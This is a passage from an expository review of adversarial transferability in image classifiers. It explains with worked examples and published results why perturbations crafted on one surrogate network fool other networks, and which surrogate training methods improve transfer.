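Suppose a target model has a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of length 1, and the perturbation budget is 1. A perturbation built from the surrogate's gradient transfers only if that gradient has a cosine of at least 0.5 with the target's, an angle of at most 60 degrees. With a cosine of 0.8, the margin falls to $-0.3$ and the target makes a mistake. With a cosine of 0.3, the margin is still 0.2 and the perturbation fails. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.018, so two models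 can be far more alike than chance would make them and still disagree about a perturbation.

If the budget in this example is 0.5, the cosine must be 1, so the perturbation works only if the surrogate's gradient has exactly the same direction as the target's. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that minimal perturbations transferred much better once scaled up.

Transfer can also work in only one direction. In the linear case, suppose model A's boundary is 0.8 from the image, model B's is 0.5 away, and the two models' gradients have a cosine of 0.6. With a budget of 1, each model's perturbation moves the image 0.6 toward the other's boundary, so A's perturbation fools B but B's does not fool A. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, recount that some researchers took such asymmetry as evidence against attributing transfer to similar boundaries,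 since similarity is symmetric. The linear case shows that a difference in distance is enough to produce the asymmetry.

Under a maximum-norm budget, the attack uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. If these signs match the target's on entries that make up a share $p$ of the target gradient's total absolute value, the attack achieves a fraction $2p-1$ of the largest possible drop in the target's margin. If half of that drop is needed to fool the target, $p$ must be at least 75%.

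The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) lists several proposed reasons why perturbations transfer between models, including similar features, similar weights, similar decision boundaries and overlapping sets of adversarial directions. For linear models these are nearly equivalent, because the weights are the gradient and also determine the direction of the boundary. Deep networks can share some of these similarities without the others, since very different weights can compute similar functions.

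### Directions that several models share

Networks may be sensitive to the same directions because they have learned the same non-robust features. The comparison of five architectures by Ilyas and colleagues fits this proposal. They trained each architecture on relabelled images containing a ResNet-50's perturbations, then measured its accuracy on the original test images. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples also transferred to separate, ordinarily trained networks of each architecture, and they fooled these networks more often when the architecture had scored higher accuracy.

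Five architectures is a small sample, though. Those that resemble ResNet-50 might also reproduce its function more closely in both tests, as Wallace's distillation account would suggest, even if some of what they reproduced were quirks of ResNet-50.

A perturbation computed without any network avoids this problem. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) averaged all the MNIST 3s, averaged all the 7s, and took the difference. They then moved each image a distance of 4 along this difference, towards the other class. People could still read the digits, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit.

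| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Deep, fully connected | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional | 99.9% | 76% |

One direction, taken from the data alone, made all four kinds of model perform worse, so at least some of the vulnerability these models share comes from the training images. The convolutional network was affected least, which suggests that it relied less on this direction than the others did.

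Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many separate directions two models share. The squared cosines between a gradient and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most $1/c^2$ perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of $c$ with the gradient. In the worked example, a perturbation needs a cosine of 0.5, so four perpendicular perturbations can all fool the model. If a cosine of 0.15 were enough, there would be 44. Using a budget of 5, the researchers constructed such sets of directions for one MNIST network and tested them on another.

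| Pair of networks | Perpendicular directions that fool the surrogate | Of these, directions that fool the target | Random mixtures that fool the surrogate | Random mixtures that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The middle columns show averages per image. The random mixtures are perturbations of length 5 drawn from the space that the directions span, so the successful perturbations fill a region rather than being isolated points.

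Tramèr and colleagues argue that the adversarial subspaces of two models are more likely to intersect the more dimensions they have. Dimension alone can't explain the overlap here, because two unrelated 44-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space normally meet only at the origin. For the subspaces to share 25 directions, the two networks must have learned something in common. The large perturbation budget also contributes a good deal, because a length of 5 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.18 per pixel, about three times that of the minimal perturbations in Szegedy's experiment.

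The same group measured the gap between two models' boundaries along a line. In the adversarial direction, an undefended network's boundary lay 1.64 from the image on average, and a second network's boundary lay 0.32 from the first, so an attack of length 5 goes past both. When the second network was trained with an early form of adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, which was still too small to stop the attack. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the direction of real images from another class.

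Two models can both be accurate and vulnerable to small perturbations without being vulnerable to the same ones. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier on images of 3s and 7s, and perturbations transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then added an artificial signal to every image by giving two central pixels opposite signs in 3s and equal signs in 7s. A linear model can't use this signal, because neither pixel predicts the class by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values. After training on the altered images, both models were still vulnerable to small perturbations. Ordinary gradient perturbations fooled the linear model and changes in the sign of the central pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation worked on the other model. The two models disagree because they have learned different features of the same images.

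### Errors transfer more easily than wrong labels

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five classified correctly. For most images, the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, which at first seems to contradict the linear account. Yet after a single step along one network's gradient, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 brightness levels out of 255, the other networks correctly classified only 7% to 25% of the images.

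The size of the perturbation resolves much of the contradiction. Liu and colleagues could fool each network on its own with changes of less than 2 brightness steps, measured in the same way. In the linear case, a cosine of about 0.09 is then enough for a perturbation of size 23 to transfer. Typical input photographs for these networks have 150,528 pixel values, and two random directions in that many dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.003. A cosine near zero could therefore be enough for transfer, while noise of the same size would still fail.

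Over such distances, though, the networks are no longer linear. Liu and colleagues mapped the predictions of all five networks on a plane through one photograph, of an anemone fish, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. The regions where the networks gave the correct label had similar outlines, and all were narrower along the gradient than along the random direction. They were narrower on both sides of the image, including the side where confidence in the correct class should, by the first-order calculation, increase. All five networks were thus fragile along the gradient, but its sign did not predict their behavior further from the image.

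The map also showed that VGG-16's correct region had a small hole near the image, where it gave a wrong label, and that the other networks had no such hole. A minimal attack on VGG-16 could stop inside this hole and would then fail on the other networks. Liu and colleagues suggest that such holes partly explain why their smallest perturbations transferred poorly, although they show only one image.

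Targeted attacks transferred much less often than untargeted ones. For each photograph, Liu and colleagues chose a wrong label far in meaning from the true one and optimised a perturbation until the surrogate gave that label. Another network gave the same label for between 0% and 4% of the images, with an average of 1.6% over all pairs. Their untargeted perturbations of about the same size fooled another network on 61% to 95% of images. An untargeted attack only has to push some wrong class above the correct one in the other network, whereas a targeted attack has to push one chosen class above 999 others. Each of those comparisons has its own gradient, and a targeted attack transfers only if the two networks' gradients are similar enough for all the close comparisons.

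In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) examined which labels the target gives to perturbed images. They considered only images that both models originally classified correctly and perturbations that fooled the surrogate. The target could then give the correct label, the same wrong label as the surrogate, or a different wrong label. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes), most of the targets' errors were the same as the surrogate's.

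In one of their targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, PGD fooled a ResNet-18 on 4,586 of 5,000 images. A VGG-16 still classified 3,910 of these correctly, gave the ResNet's wrong label on 426 and gave a different wrong label on 250. So when the VGG-16 was fooled, it made the same mistake as the ResNet 63% of the time, compared with the 11% expected if its wrong labels were random across the nine wrong classes.

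For targeted attacks on a set of aircraft photographs with 100 classes, the share of same mistakes between the same two designs was only 6.0% to 9.8%, compared with about 1% for random choice. Waseda and colleagues found a much higher share for untargeted attacks on the same set. Wrong labels can therefore carry shared information, despite the low targeted figures of Liu and colleagues. An untargeted attack tends to move the image towards the nearest wrong class, and the models often agree on which class that is. In Liu's map, for instance, all three ResNets first mistook the anemone fish for an orange.

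Even nearly identical models make different mistakes. Two networks with the same design, training images and starting weights, trained with a different image order and other random variations, still made different mistakes on about 20% of STL-10 images under a targeted one-step attack. A network and an earlier version of itself also disagreed on some images. Larger perturbations increased the number of same mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones. A gap between the models' decision boundaries should matter less as the perturbation grows, so there must be another reason these disagreements persist.

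### One perturbation with features of two classes

Waseda and colleagues think that an adversarial example can contain non-robust features of several classes, and that models weigh them differently. For example, a perturbed image of a cat might contain some features of "dog" and some of "frog". One model might classify it as a dog and another as a frog, depending on which features each relies on more.

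To test this, they perturbed each training image so that one network would give it a random label $t_1$ and a second network another random label $t_2$. The attack minimises the sum of the two losses,

$$J_1(x+\delta,t_1)+J_2(x+\delta,t_2),$$

within a fixed Euclidean budget. It succeeded on both networks at once for more than 90% of the CIFAR-10 and STL-10 images. This is less strange than it sounds, because unless two gradients are parallel, each has a component that the other lacks, and an attacker can use these components to move the two models separately.

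As in the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, they then trained new networks on the perturbed images, once with the labels $t_1$ and once with $t_2$, and tested the networks on clean photographs.

| Dataset and attacked pair | New network | Accuracy after training on $t_1$ | Accuracy after training on $t_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 10.2% |
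| | VGG-16 variant | 53.9% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights | ResNet-18 | 50.1% | 59.2% |
| | VGG-16 variant | 54.1% | 58.9% |
| STL-10, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| | VGG-16 variant | 25.4% | 56.0% |

Guessing would give 10%. In all but one of these cases, a new network trained on the same images learned the classes from either set of labels. Robust features may have leaked into the random labels, but Goh's estimate of such leakage was far below most of these figures.

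The exception is the ResNet-18 that learned nothing from the labels chosen for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The training run may have failed, or ResNet-18 may be unable to use the features that fooled VGG-16. A failed run is at least as likely, because the same architecture learned well from VGG-16's labels on STL-10.

The experiment shows that one small perturbation can contain features of two classes. It doesn't show that such features cause the different mistakes seen earlier, because those came from ordinary attacks on a single network, while this attack deliberately added both sets of features. Waseda and colleagues don't claim that non-robust features explain every case. A direct test would be to take the ordinary adversarial examples on which two networks had disagreed and relabel them with the second network's wrong answers.

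### How much depends on the random seed

Katzir and Elovici asked how well an attacker could predict transfer if he knew everything about the target except its random starting weights. They trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, differing only in those weights, and used two as surrogates and 100 as targets. For each of 100 test images, they computed 100 perturbations on each surrogate, with attack settings matched between the two. They then checked whether each matched pair of perturbations had the same outcome on the targets.

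The outcomes agreed in 82% of cases for targeted transfer, where the target had to give the same wrong label as the surrogate, and in 80% for untargeted transfer. But in most of these cases, both perturbations had failed. After Katzir and Elovici excluded the perturbations that fooled no target, agreement fell to 14% for targeted transfer and 27% for untargeted transfer.

These lower figures should be compared with chance, because two unrelated attacks that rarely succeed will seldom succeed together. If each case is one pair of matching perturbations tried on one target, the figures imply that about 12% of the targeted attempts and 17% of the untargeted ones succeeded. With those success rates, two unrelated surrogates would both succeed in about 6% of the targeted cases and 10% of the untargeted cases in which at least one did. The real surrogates agreed two to three times as often. This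 is evidence that they share directions, but the agreement is much too weak to predict a single outcome.

Even that agreement may come partly from the images. In an earlier experiment on MNIST, the chance of fooling a target varied far more between images than between perturbations of one image, with standard deviations of 0.18 overall and 0.02 within an image. An image close to every network's decision boundary is easy to push across it, whichever surrogate is used to find the direction.

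The method of attack also makes the networks look more different than they are. Katzir and Elovici used an algorithm that moves along the surrogate's boundary, so its perturbations end just past that boundary. According to the linear calculation, a small difference between boundaries matters most for these perturbations. On MNIST, the perturbations fooled only 8% of other networks on average. Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker can't in practice predict whether a given adversarial example will transfer. That is reasonable for perturbations close to the boundary, but they didn't test larger ones.

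The same MNIST perturbations fooled random forests, which combine many decision trees, 74% of the time. Random forests are built differently from the surrogate, so a high transfer rate doesn't by itself show that two models use the same features. The target may just have decision boundaries very close to the images. Success against the networks and success against the forests were weakly correlated, at 0.24.

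Katzir and Elovici attribute the role of chance to a shortage of training data. In parts of input space with many images, the data determine the boundary. Where there are few, the loss hardly changes the network, so the random starting weights still affect the boundary. Tanay and Griffin's tilted-boundary explanation depends on a similar lack of data.

### The same predictions with different gradients

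*Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prediction similarity, which is how often two models give the same output, from gradient similarity, which is how closely their gradients agree. Gradient similarity is the one that matters for transfer. Two networks with 95% accuracy must agree on at least 90% of test images, but perturbations can still fail to transfer between them if their gradients differ.

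A case with three pixels shows how they come apart. Suppose that in all natural images the second and third pixels are zero, and that two models compute the scores

$$f(x)=x_1+3x_2,\qquad h(x)=x_1+3x_3.$$

On natural images both scores equal $x_1$, so the models make the same predictions with the same confidence. Their gradients are $(1,3,0)$ and $(1,0,3)$, which have a cosine of 0.1. For an image with $x_1=0.5$, a perturbation of length 0.16 is enough to fool either model if it follows that model's own gradient. But a perturbation of length 1 against the gradient of $f$ lowers the score of $h$ by only 0.32, so $h$ still classifies the image correctly. Accuracy on natural images can't reveal this difference, because natural images don't vary in the directions where the models differ.

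Two models can also have the same gradients but disagree on many labels, for example when their scores differ only by a constant. Chen and colleagues cite a low-accuracy surrogate whose perturbations transferred well.

They don't offer independent evidence that gradient similarity causes transfer, because they measure similarity by the transfer rate. This measure therefore reflects everything that affects transfer, such as how close the target's boundary is and how quickly the gradients turn. Liu and colleagues measured a narrower quantity, the cosine between gradients at the original image, which can be near zero even when the transfer rate is high.

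### Shared pixels and private representations

If two models gave the same output on every possible input, not just on natural images, they would be the same function and have the same adversarial examples. They could still represent inputs differently inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why perturbations of inputs often transfer while perturbations of internal representations mostly don't.

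They write a network as $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a vector of $H$ activations and $w$ is the readout direction. A second network rotates the activations by a random matrix and rotates $w$ to match. The two rotations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the pixels has exactly the same effect on both outputs.

Now add a perturbation $\delta$ to the activations instead. The most harmful choice for the first network is a multiple of $w$. Adding the same numbers to the second network's activations gives

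$$\frac{\text{harm to the second network}}{\text{harm to the first}}=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|_2^2}=\cos\theta,$$

where $Q$ is the rotation and $\theta$ the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. For a random rotation this cosine has mean 0 and variance $1/H$. With 512 activations its typical size is 0.044, and it is as likely to help the network as to harm it. The probability that it reaches 0.5 in either direction is less than one in $10^{27}$. The formula is again the cosine between two gradients, but now with respect to activations, for which the two networks have no common set of axes.

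Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They searched for a single perturbation that would make networks classify 20 images from one class as another chosen class. When they added it to the pixels, it worked about as well on new networks as on those used to compute it, or slightly less well. When they added it to a hidden layer, it worked on the original networks but rarely on new ones. Perturbations of the earliest hidden layer tested transferred best, possibly because the networks' representations have not diverged much by that point.

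The maximum-norm budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget was eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so the high transfer rate for pixels may not hold for small perturbations. The contrast with hidden layers is more useful, and Gupta and colleagues found an exception that supports their explanation of it. Perturbations of internal representations did transfer between versions of one language model fine-tuned on different data. The activations of these versions had cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

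Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the calculation helps explain transfer under the superposition account, which holds that interference between internal features makes networks fragile. A rotation leaves the angles between feature directions unchanged, so two networks could store their features in entirely different directions and still have the same interference and be vulnerable to the same pixel changes. If the angles differed too, perturbations that exploit interference should transfer badly.

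### Sorting the disagreements

When models can't learn from each other's perturbations, the clearest cause is that they use different features. The linear and quadratic classifiers with the planted signal did so by construction. Models trained by different methods probably do too, since Li and colleagues found that features from contrastive learning were of little use to supervised networks. Perturbations that an attack deliberately keeps from transferring, like Nakkiran's, are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because other attacks don't search for them.

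Two networks with the same architecture, training set and starting weights are unlikely to have learned entirely different features. If a perturbation fools both but they give different wrong labels, and still do as the perturbation grows, the most plausible explanation is that they use the same features differently. The relabelling results of Waseda and colleagues support this explanation but do not prove it.

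Local curvature and small gaps between boundaries best explain why a minimal perturbation fails to transfer, for example when it ends in VGG-16's hole or stops just past a surrogate's boundary. If this explanation is right, larger perturbations should transfer more often. But a larger perturbation also lowers the cosine that transfer requires, so it can transfer despite differences in the models' features, and better transfer would not show which obstacle had been overcome. Separating the two would require measuring the cosine and the distances to both models' boundaries for the same images, then checking whether these measurements predict which perturbations transfer.

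## Which surrogate models give perturbations that transfer?

If perturbations transfer because networks share features, the best surrogates should be those that rely on features many other networks also use. Researchers can test this by keeping the attack and the targets fixed and changing only how they train the surrogate. The results support a role for shared features, but a surrogate's perturbations can also transfer much better without its gradient becoming any more like the target's.

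### A little adversarial training

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon compared ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in their adversarial training. One was trained normally on ImageNet, and the others were trained to resist perturbations up to a Euclidean length that ranged from 0.01 to 5 across models. They ran a targeted attack on 1,000 photographs, each with its own wrong target label, and allowed it to change every pixel value by up to 16/255.

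| Target model | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Inception V3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The first five targets are convolutional networks. ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match photographs with short descriptions rather than to predict ImageNet's labels. A training budget of 0.1 also raised the success rate on every target when the attack used either of two other loss functions.

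A training perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, changes each value by only about a fifteenth of a brightness step. The attack can use perturbations of length up to about 24, so it can still easily change features that survive the training perturbations.

Attacks on the convolutional targets succeeded most often when the surrogate's training budget was 0.1, and less often as the surrogate became more robust. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary targets use, so an attack on it does not change those features.

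A small example shows how this could produce both the rise and the fall. Suppose an ordinary target responds equally strongly to three features with perpendicular directions in pixel space. One is robust, one is slightly fragile and common to most networks, and one is very fragile and found only in this network. An ordinary surrogate uses the first two and a very fragile feature of its own, so its gradient has a cosine of 0.67 with the target's. A slightly robust surrogate drops its very fragile feature, and the cosine rises to 0.82. A very robust surrogate also drops the slightly fragile feature, and the cosine falls to 0.58.

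Against a robust target that uses only the robust feature, the same three surrogates have cosines of 0.58, 0.71 and 1, so extra robustness always helps. This matches experiments in which perturbations from the ordinary surrogate failed against targets trained with a budget of 3, and success rose substantially with the surrogate's robustness. But nobody removed particular features from the surrogates, so the explanation for the later fall remains a hypothesis.

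Springer and colleagues also looked for shared features more directly. They perturbed one photograph until its activations in the surrogate's last hidden layer resembled those of a second photograph, then measured the cosine similarity between the two images' activations in other networks. In VGG16, the average cosine was 0.333 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.528 with a training budget of 0.1, and 0.333 again with a budget of 5. In ViT, it rose from 0.066 with an ordinary surrogate to 0.206 at a budget of 0.5, then fell to 0.086.

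These changes are more informative than the levels. In CLIP the cosine was already 0.529 with the ordinary surrogate, even though that surrogate's targeted attacks on CLIP almost never worked. The test also used large perturbations, up to 16/255, so a surrogate could do better either because it shares more features with the other network or because its gradient changes less over that distance.

### Smoothness and gradient similarity

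Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, separate these two possibilities. For a surrogate $F$ and a target $G$ they define

$$\sigma_F=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2J_F(x,y)\big)\big],\qquad S(x,y)=\frac{\nabla_xJ_F\cdot\nabla_xJ_G}{\|\nabla_xJ_F\|_2\,\|\nabla_xJ_G\|_2}.$$

The first quantity is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the data. It measures how quickly the surrogate's gradient changes with the image, so it is smaller for smoother models. The second quantity is the gradient similarity at the original image.

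The earlier two-model calculation assumed constant gradients, but in real networks the gradient changes direction as the input moves. If the surrogate's gradient has length 1 and the curvature is at most 0.5 in every direction, moving the input a distance of 1 can turn the gradient by up to 30 degrees. With a curvature of at most 0.1, the limit is about 6 degrees. The later steps of an attack on a smooth surrogate therefore go in roughly the same direction as the first.

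Zhang and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that the probability of transfer is at least

$$C-k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}},$$

where $\underline{S}$ is the lowest gradient similarity anywhere in the data and $C$ and $k$ are positive. $C$ increases when the surrogate is smoother and when both models are more accurate. The square root comes from the distance between two vectors of length 1, which is $\sqrt{2-2S}$ when their cosine is $S$.

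The theorem guarantees more transfer when the surrogate is smooth and its gradients resemble the target's. For realistic networks, however, it guarantees nothing. An ordinary ResNet-18 and VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 had an average gradient similarity of 0.141. For an attack that nearly always fools the surrogate, $k$ is around $\sqrt2$, so the subtracted term is about 1.3. The bound would equal $C$ if the gradients were identical, so $C$ can't exceed 1. Subtracting 1.3 therefore puts the bound below zero. The theorem gives the direction of each effect, but their size has to be measured in experiments.

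Adversarial training affects both the surrogate's curvature and its similarity to the target. At an image where the loss is at a minimum, the worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\epsilon^2$. Training against such perturbations therefore penalises curvature, and the penalty grows with the training budget $\epsilon$. In the measurements, curvature dropped steeply at small budgets and then levelled off, while similarity to ordinary targets kept declining. On this account, increasing the budget improves transfer while curvature is falling quickly and worsens it once only similarity is still falling.

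Zhang and colleagues then trained surrogates in other ways. The table gives the success rates of untargeted PGD at 8/255 against a VGG16 target. The surrogate is a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Where the table gives two rates, they are for the weakest and strongest settings of the method.

| Surrogate training | What it changes | Gradient similarity, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNette |
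|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 0.141 | 71.4% | 28.7% |
| Cutout | Blanks out part of each image | 0.103 | 71.9%, 53.1% | 28.3%, 25.1% |
| Mixup | Blends two images and their labels | 0.035 | 49.1%, 27.6% | 20.7%, 11.5% |
| CutMix | Pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels | 0.036 | 37.6%, 15.7% | 16.5%, 8.9% |
| Label smoothing | Gives wrong classes some probability | 0.047 | 44.8%, 46.8% | 13.2%, 9.1% |
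| Adversarial training | Adds perturbed images | 0.139 | 82.7% | 52.1% |
| Input-gradient penalty | Penalises the loss gradient at the pixels | 0.139 | 93.2% | 62.5% |
| Jacobian penalty | Penalises the logits' gradients at the pixels | 0.185 | 91.3% | 68.5% |
| Weight-gradient penalty | Penalises the loss gradient at the weights | 0.153 | 87.1% | 33.3% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | Keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly | 0.196 | 94.1% | 58.7% |
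| Sharpness-aware minimisation with Jacobian penalty | Both | 0.219 | 96.6% | 76.6% |

The first group of methods, from Cutout to label smoothing, is data augmentation. All four lowered similarity on CIFAR-10, and the three that alter labels lowered it most. Their effect on smoothness varied. Label smoothing made the surrogates smoother on both datasets, but their perturbations still transferred worse than those from ordinary surrogates, so smoothness doesn't help if the gradient points in the wrong direction for the target.

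Gradient regularisation, which covers gradient penalties and sharpness-aware minimisation, generally made surrogates smoother, and penalties on gradients with respect to the input pixels had the largest effect. With the input-gradient penalty, similarity hardly changed, but the transfer success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 71.4% to 93.2%.

Adversarial training didn't raise the similarity to an ordinary VGG16 either, even with a training budget of only 0.01. This doesn't fit well with Springer and colleagues' explanation, because dropping private features should bring the gradients closer together, as in the three-feature example. Similarity to an adversarially trained VGG16 did rise, from 0.131 to 0.178, as expected from the example. The measurements cover only the gradient at the original image, so they can't rule out a closer match later in the attack.

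Zhang and colleagues think similarity falls because augmentation and adversarial training change the distribution of the training data, which leads models to learn different gradients. If so, two models trained on similarly altered data should have more similar gradients, and some did. An ordinary surrogate had a similarity of 0.038 with a VGG16 trained on Mixup, whereas a Mixup surrogate had 0.160. For adversarial training, they attribute the drop to perturbed images that lie off the data manifold, but they did not test this by keeping the perturbations on the manifold. Their hypothesis is also compatible with an explanation based on features, since changing the training data can change which features a network learns.

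### Stopping the training early

A surrogate can also transfer better if its training stops before it reaches its best accuracy. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs and computed perturbations on versions saved along the way. Perturbations from the fully trained surrogate reduced a separately trained ResNet-18 to 22.4% accuracy, while those from the intermediate version that transferred best reduced it to 2.2%. For a GoogLeNet target, the figures were 35.4% and 5.6%. These attacks used a maximum-norm budget of 0.05, about 60% larger than the usual 8/255.

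Gradient similarity rose sharply after epoch 30, about when transfer improved. In many cases it then stayed high while transfer got worse, so it can't explain the later decline. The surrogate's loss was much less curved at the best intermediate epoch than at the end. One architecture, MobileNetV2, had no such dip in curvature and gained the least from stopping early. Miller and Vosoughi concluded that similarity and curvature both matter. They found no benefit from stopping early when both models were robust.

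In 2021, Philipp Benz, Chaoning Zhang, Vikram Nitin and others proposed instead that networks learn mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later. Perturbations from an early-stopped surrogate would then transfer well because the surrogate has not yet learned the non-robust features that work poorly for other models.

In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) tested whether networks learn robust features first, using the filtered and relabelled datasets of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained one surrogate on the robust dataset and another on the non-robust one, and used each to attack ten ordinary networks at every epoch. If robust features come first, transfer from the robust-dataset surrogate should fall during training, while transfer from the other should rise as it learns non-robust features. Instead, transfer from both peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and then declined,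 as it did for a surrogate trained on the original photographs.

The reverse experiment used a surrogate trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to attack networks trained on the robust dataset and on three non-robust ones. The same surrogate epoch worked best against all four. If training had replaced robust features with non-robust ones, the best epoch should have been later for the non-robust targets.

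This is good evidence against a simple switch from one kind of feature to the other. It is weaker evidence against a graded version, in which networks learn moderately fragile features before extremely fragile ones. That order could hold even within a non-robust dataset, and early stopping would still help by leaving out the most fragile features. Crawford and colleagues also found that the robust images still contain non-robust features, so the datasets separate the two kinds of feature imperfectly.

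Gubri and colleagues traced the timing of peak transfer to the learning rate, the size of each training step. Their schedule cut the rate to a tenth at epochs 50 and 100, and transfer peaked just after each cut. When they trained new surrogates with a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with the cut. There was no peak when the learning rate stayed constant. The best stopping time therefore depends on the schedule, not just on how long the network has trained.

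Each cut also brought a sudden fall in sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly:

$$\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho}L(w+e)-L(w).$$

Gubri and colleagues propose that large training steps bounce the network between the walls of a valley in the loss, while smaller steps let it descend to a fairly flat area, from which perturbations transfer well. They suggest that further training lowers the loss but takes the network into narrow holes, where what it has learned is too specific to that network for perturbations to transfer well.

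Sharpness-aware minimisation is designed to avoid such holes. At each step it moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Gubri and colleagues used a much larger $\rho$ than usual and compared the resulting ResNet-50 surrogates at a budget of 4/255.

| Surrogate training | Average success on ten ImageNet targets | Average success on ten CIFAR-10 targets |
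|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, complete | 17.81% | 56.06% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 19.97% | 70.16% |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.74% | 62.45% |
| Sharpness-aware, large $\rho$ | 48.75% | 85.50% |

Better accuracy can't explain the gain in transfer, because on ImageNet a ResNet-18 trained with the large $\rho$ was less accurate on clean images than one trained ordinarily (67.89% against 69.84%). Strong regularisation doesn't always improve transfer, since increasing the penalty on large weights made it worse.

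Flatness here concerns changes to the weights, whereas the smoothness that Zhang and colleagues measure concerns changes to the pixels, and neither need imply the other. In their experiments, sharpness-aware minimisation smoothed the loss in pixel space less than direct penalties did, but its gradients were more similar to VGG16's than those of any other single method in the table. Flat regions may therefore help largely by giving gradients that other networks share. This is plausible because a network that still works after its weights change can't depend much on details that only one exact setting of the weights produces. If so, the flatness explanation is partly a feature explanation, though neither group tested that link.

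### Robust surrogates against robust targets

More models now have some adversarial training, so both the surrogate and the target may be robust. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet with a maximum-norm budget of 2/255. These included convolutional networks with as few as 2.6 million parameters and vision transformers with as many as 304 million. They then tested transfer from four small surrogate architectures to eight large target architectures, using an ordinary and a robust version of each.

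They attacked 2,000 photographs at 16/255 with a method that averages the surrogate's gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. The clean accuracies in the table are averages of their figures for the individual targets.

| Surrogates | Targets | Clean accuracy of targets | Accuracy under attack | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
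| Robust | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Robust surrogates had a modest advantage against ordinary targets and a very large one against robust targets. Awad and colleagues compare accuracies under attack without adjusting for clean accuracy. This makes robust targets look more vulnerable than ordinary ones to attacks from robust surrogates, although both kinds lost about 51 or 52 points. The attacks allowed perturbations eight times as large as those allowed in training, so the result doesn't mean that adversarial training fails against perturbations of the size it was meant for.

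Awad and colleagues argue that robust surrogates target features that many models share because those features belong to the visible object. They support this with maps of the pixels that most influence a prediction. For a photograph of an ostrich, the map for the robust DenseNet-121 highlighted the head, body and legs, while the map for the ordinary network highlighted feather texture and patches of background. These maps are suggestive, but they describe predictions on clean photographs, so they don't show that the perturbations changed those parts of the image or that such changes caused the transfer. Awad and colleagues also did not measure curvature or gradient similarity, and because they used a single training budget, they could not look for the rise and fall that Springer and colleagues reported.

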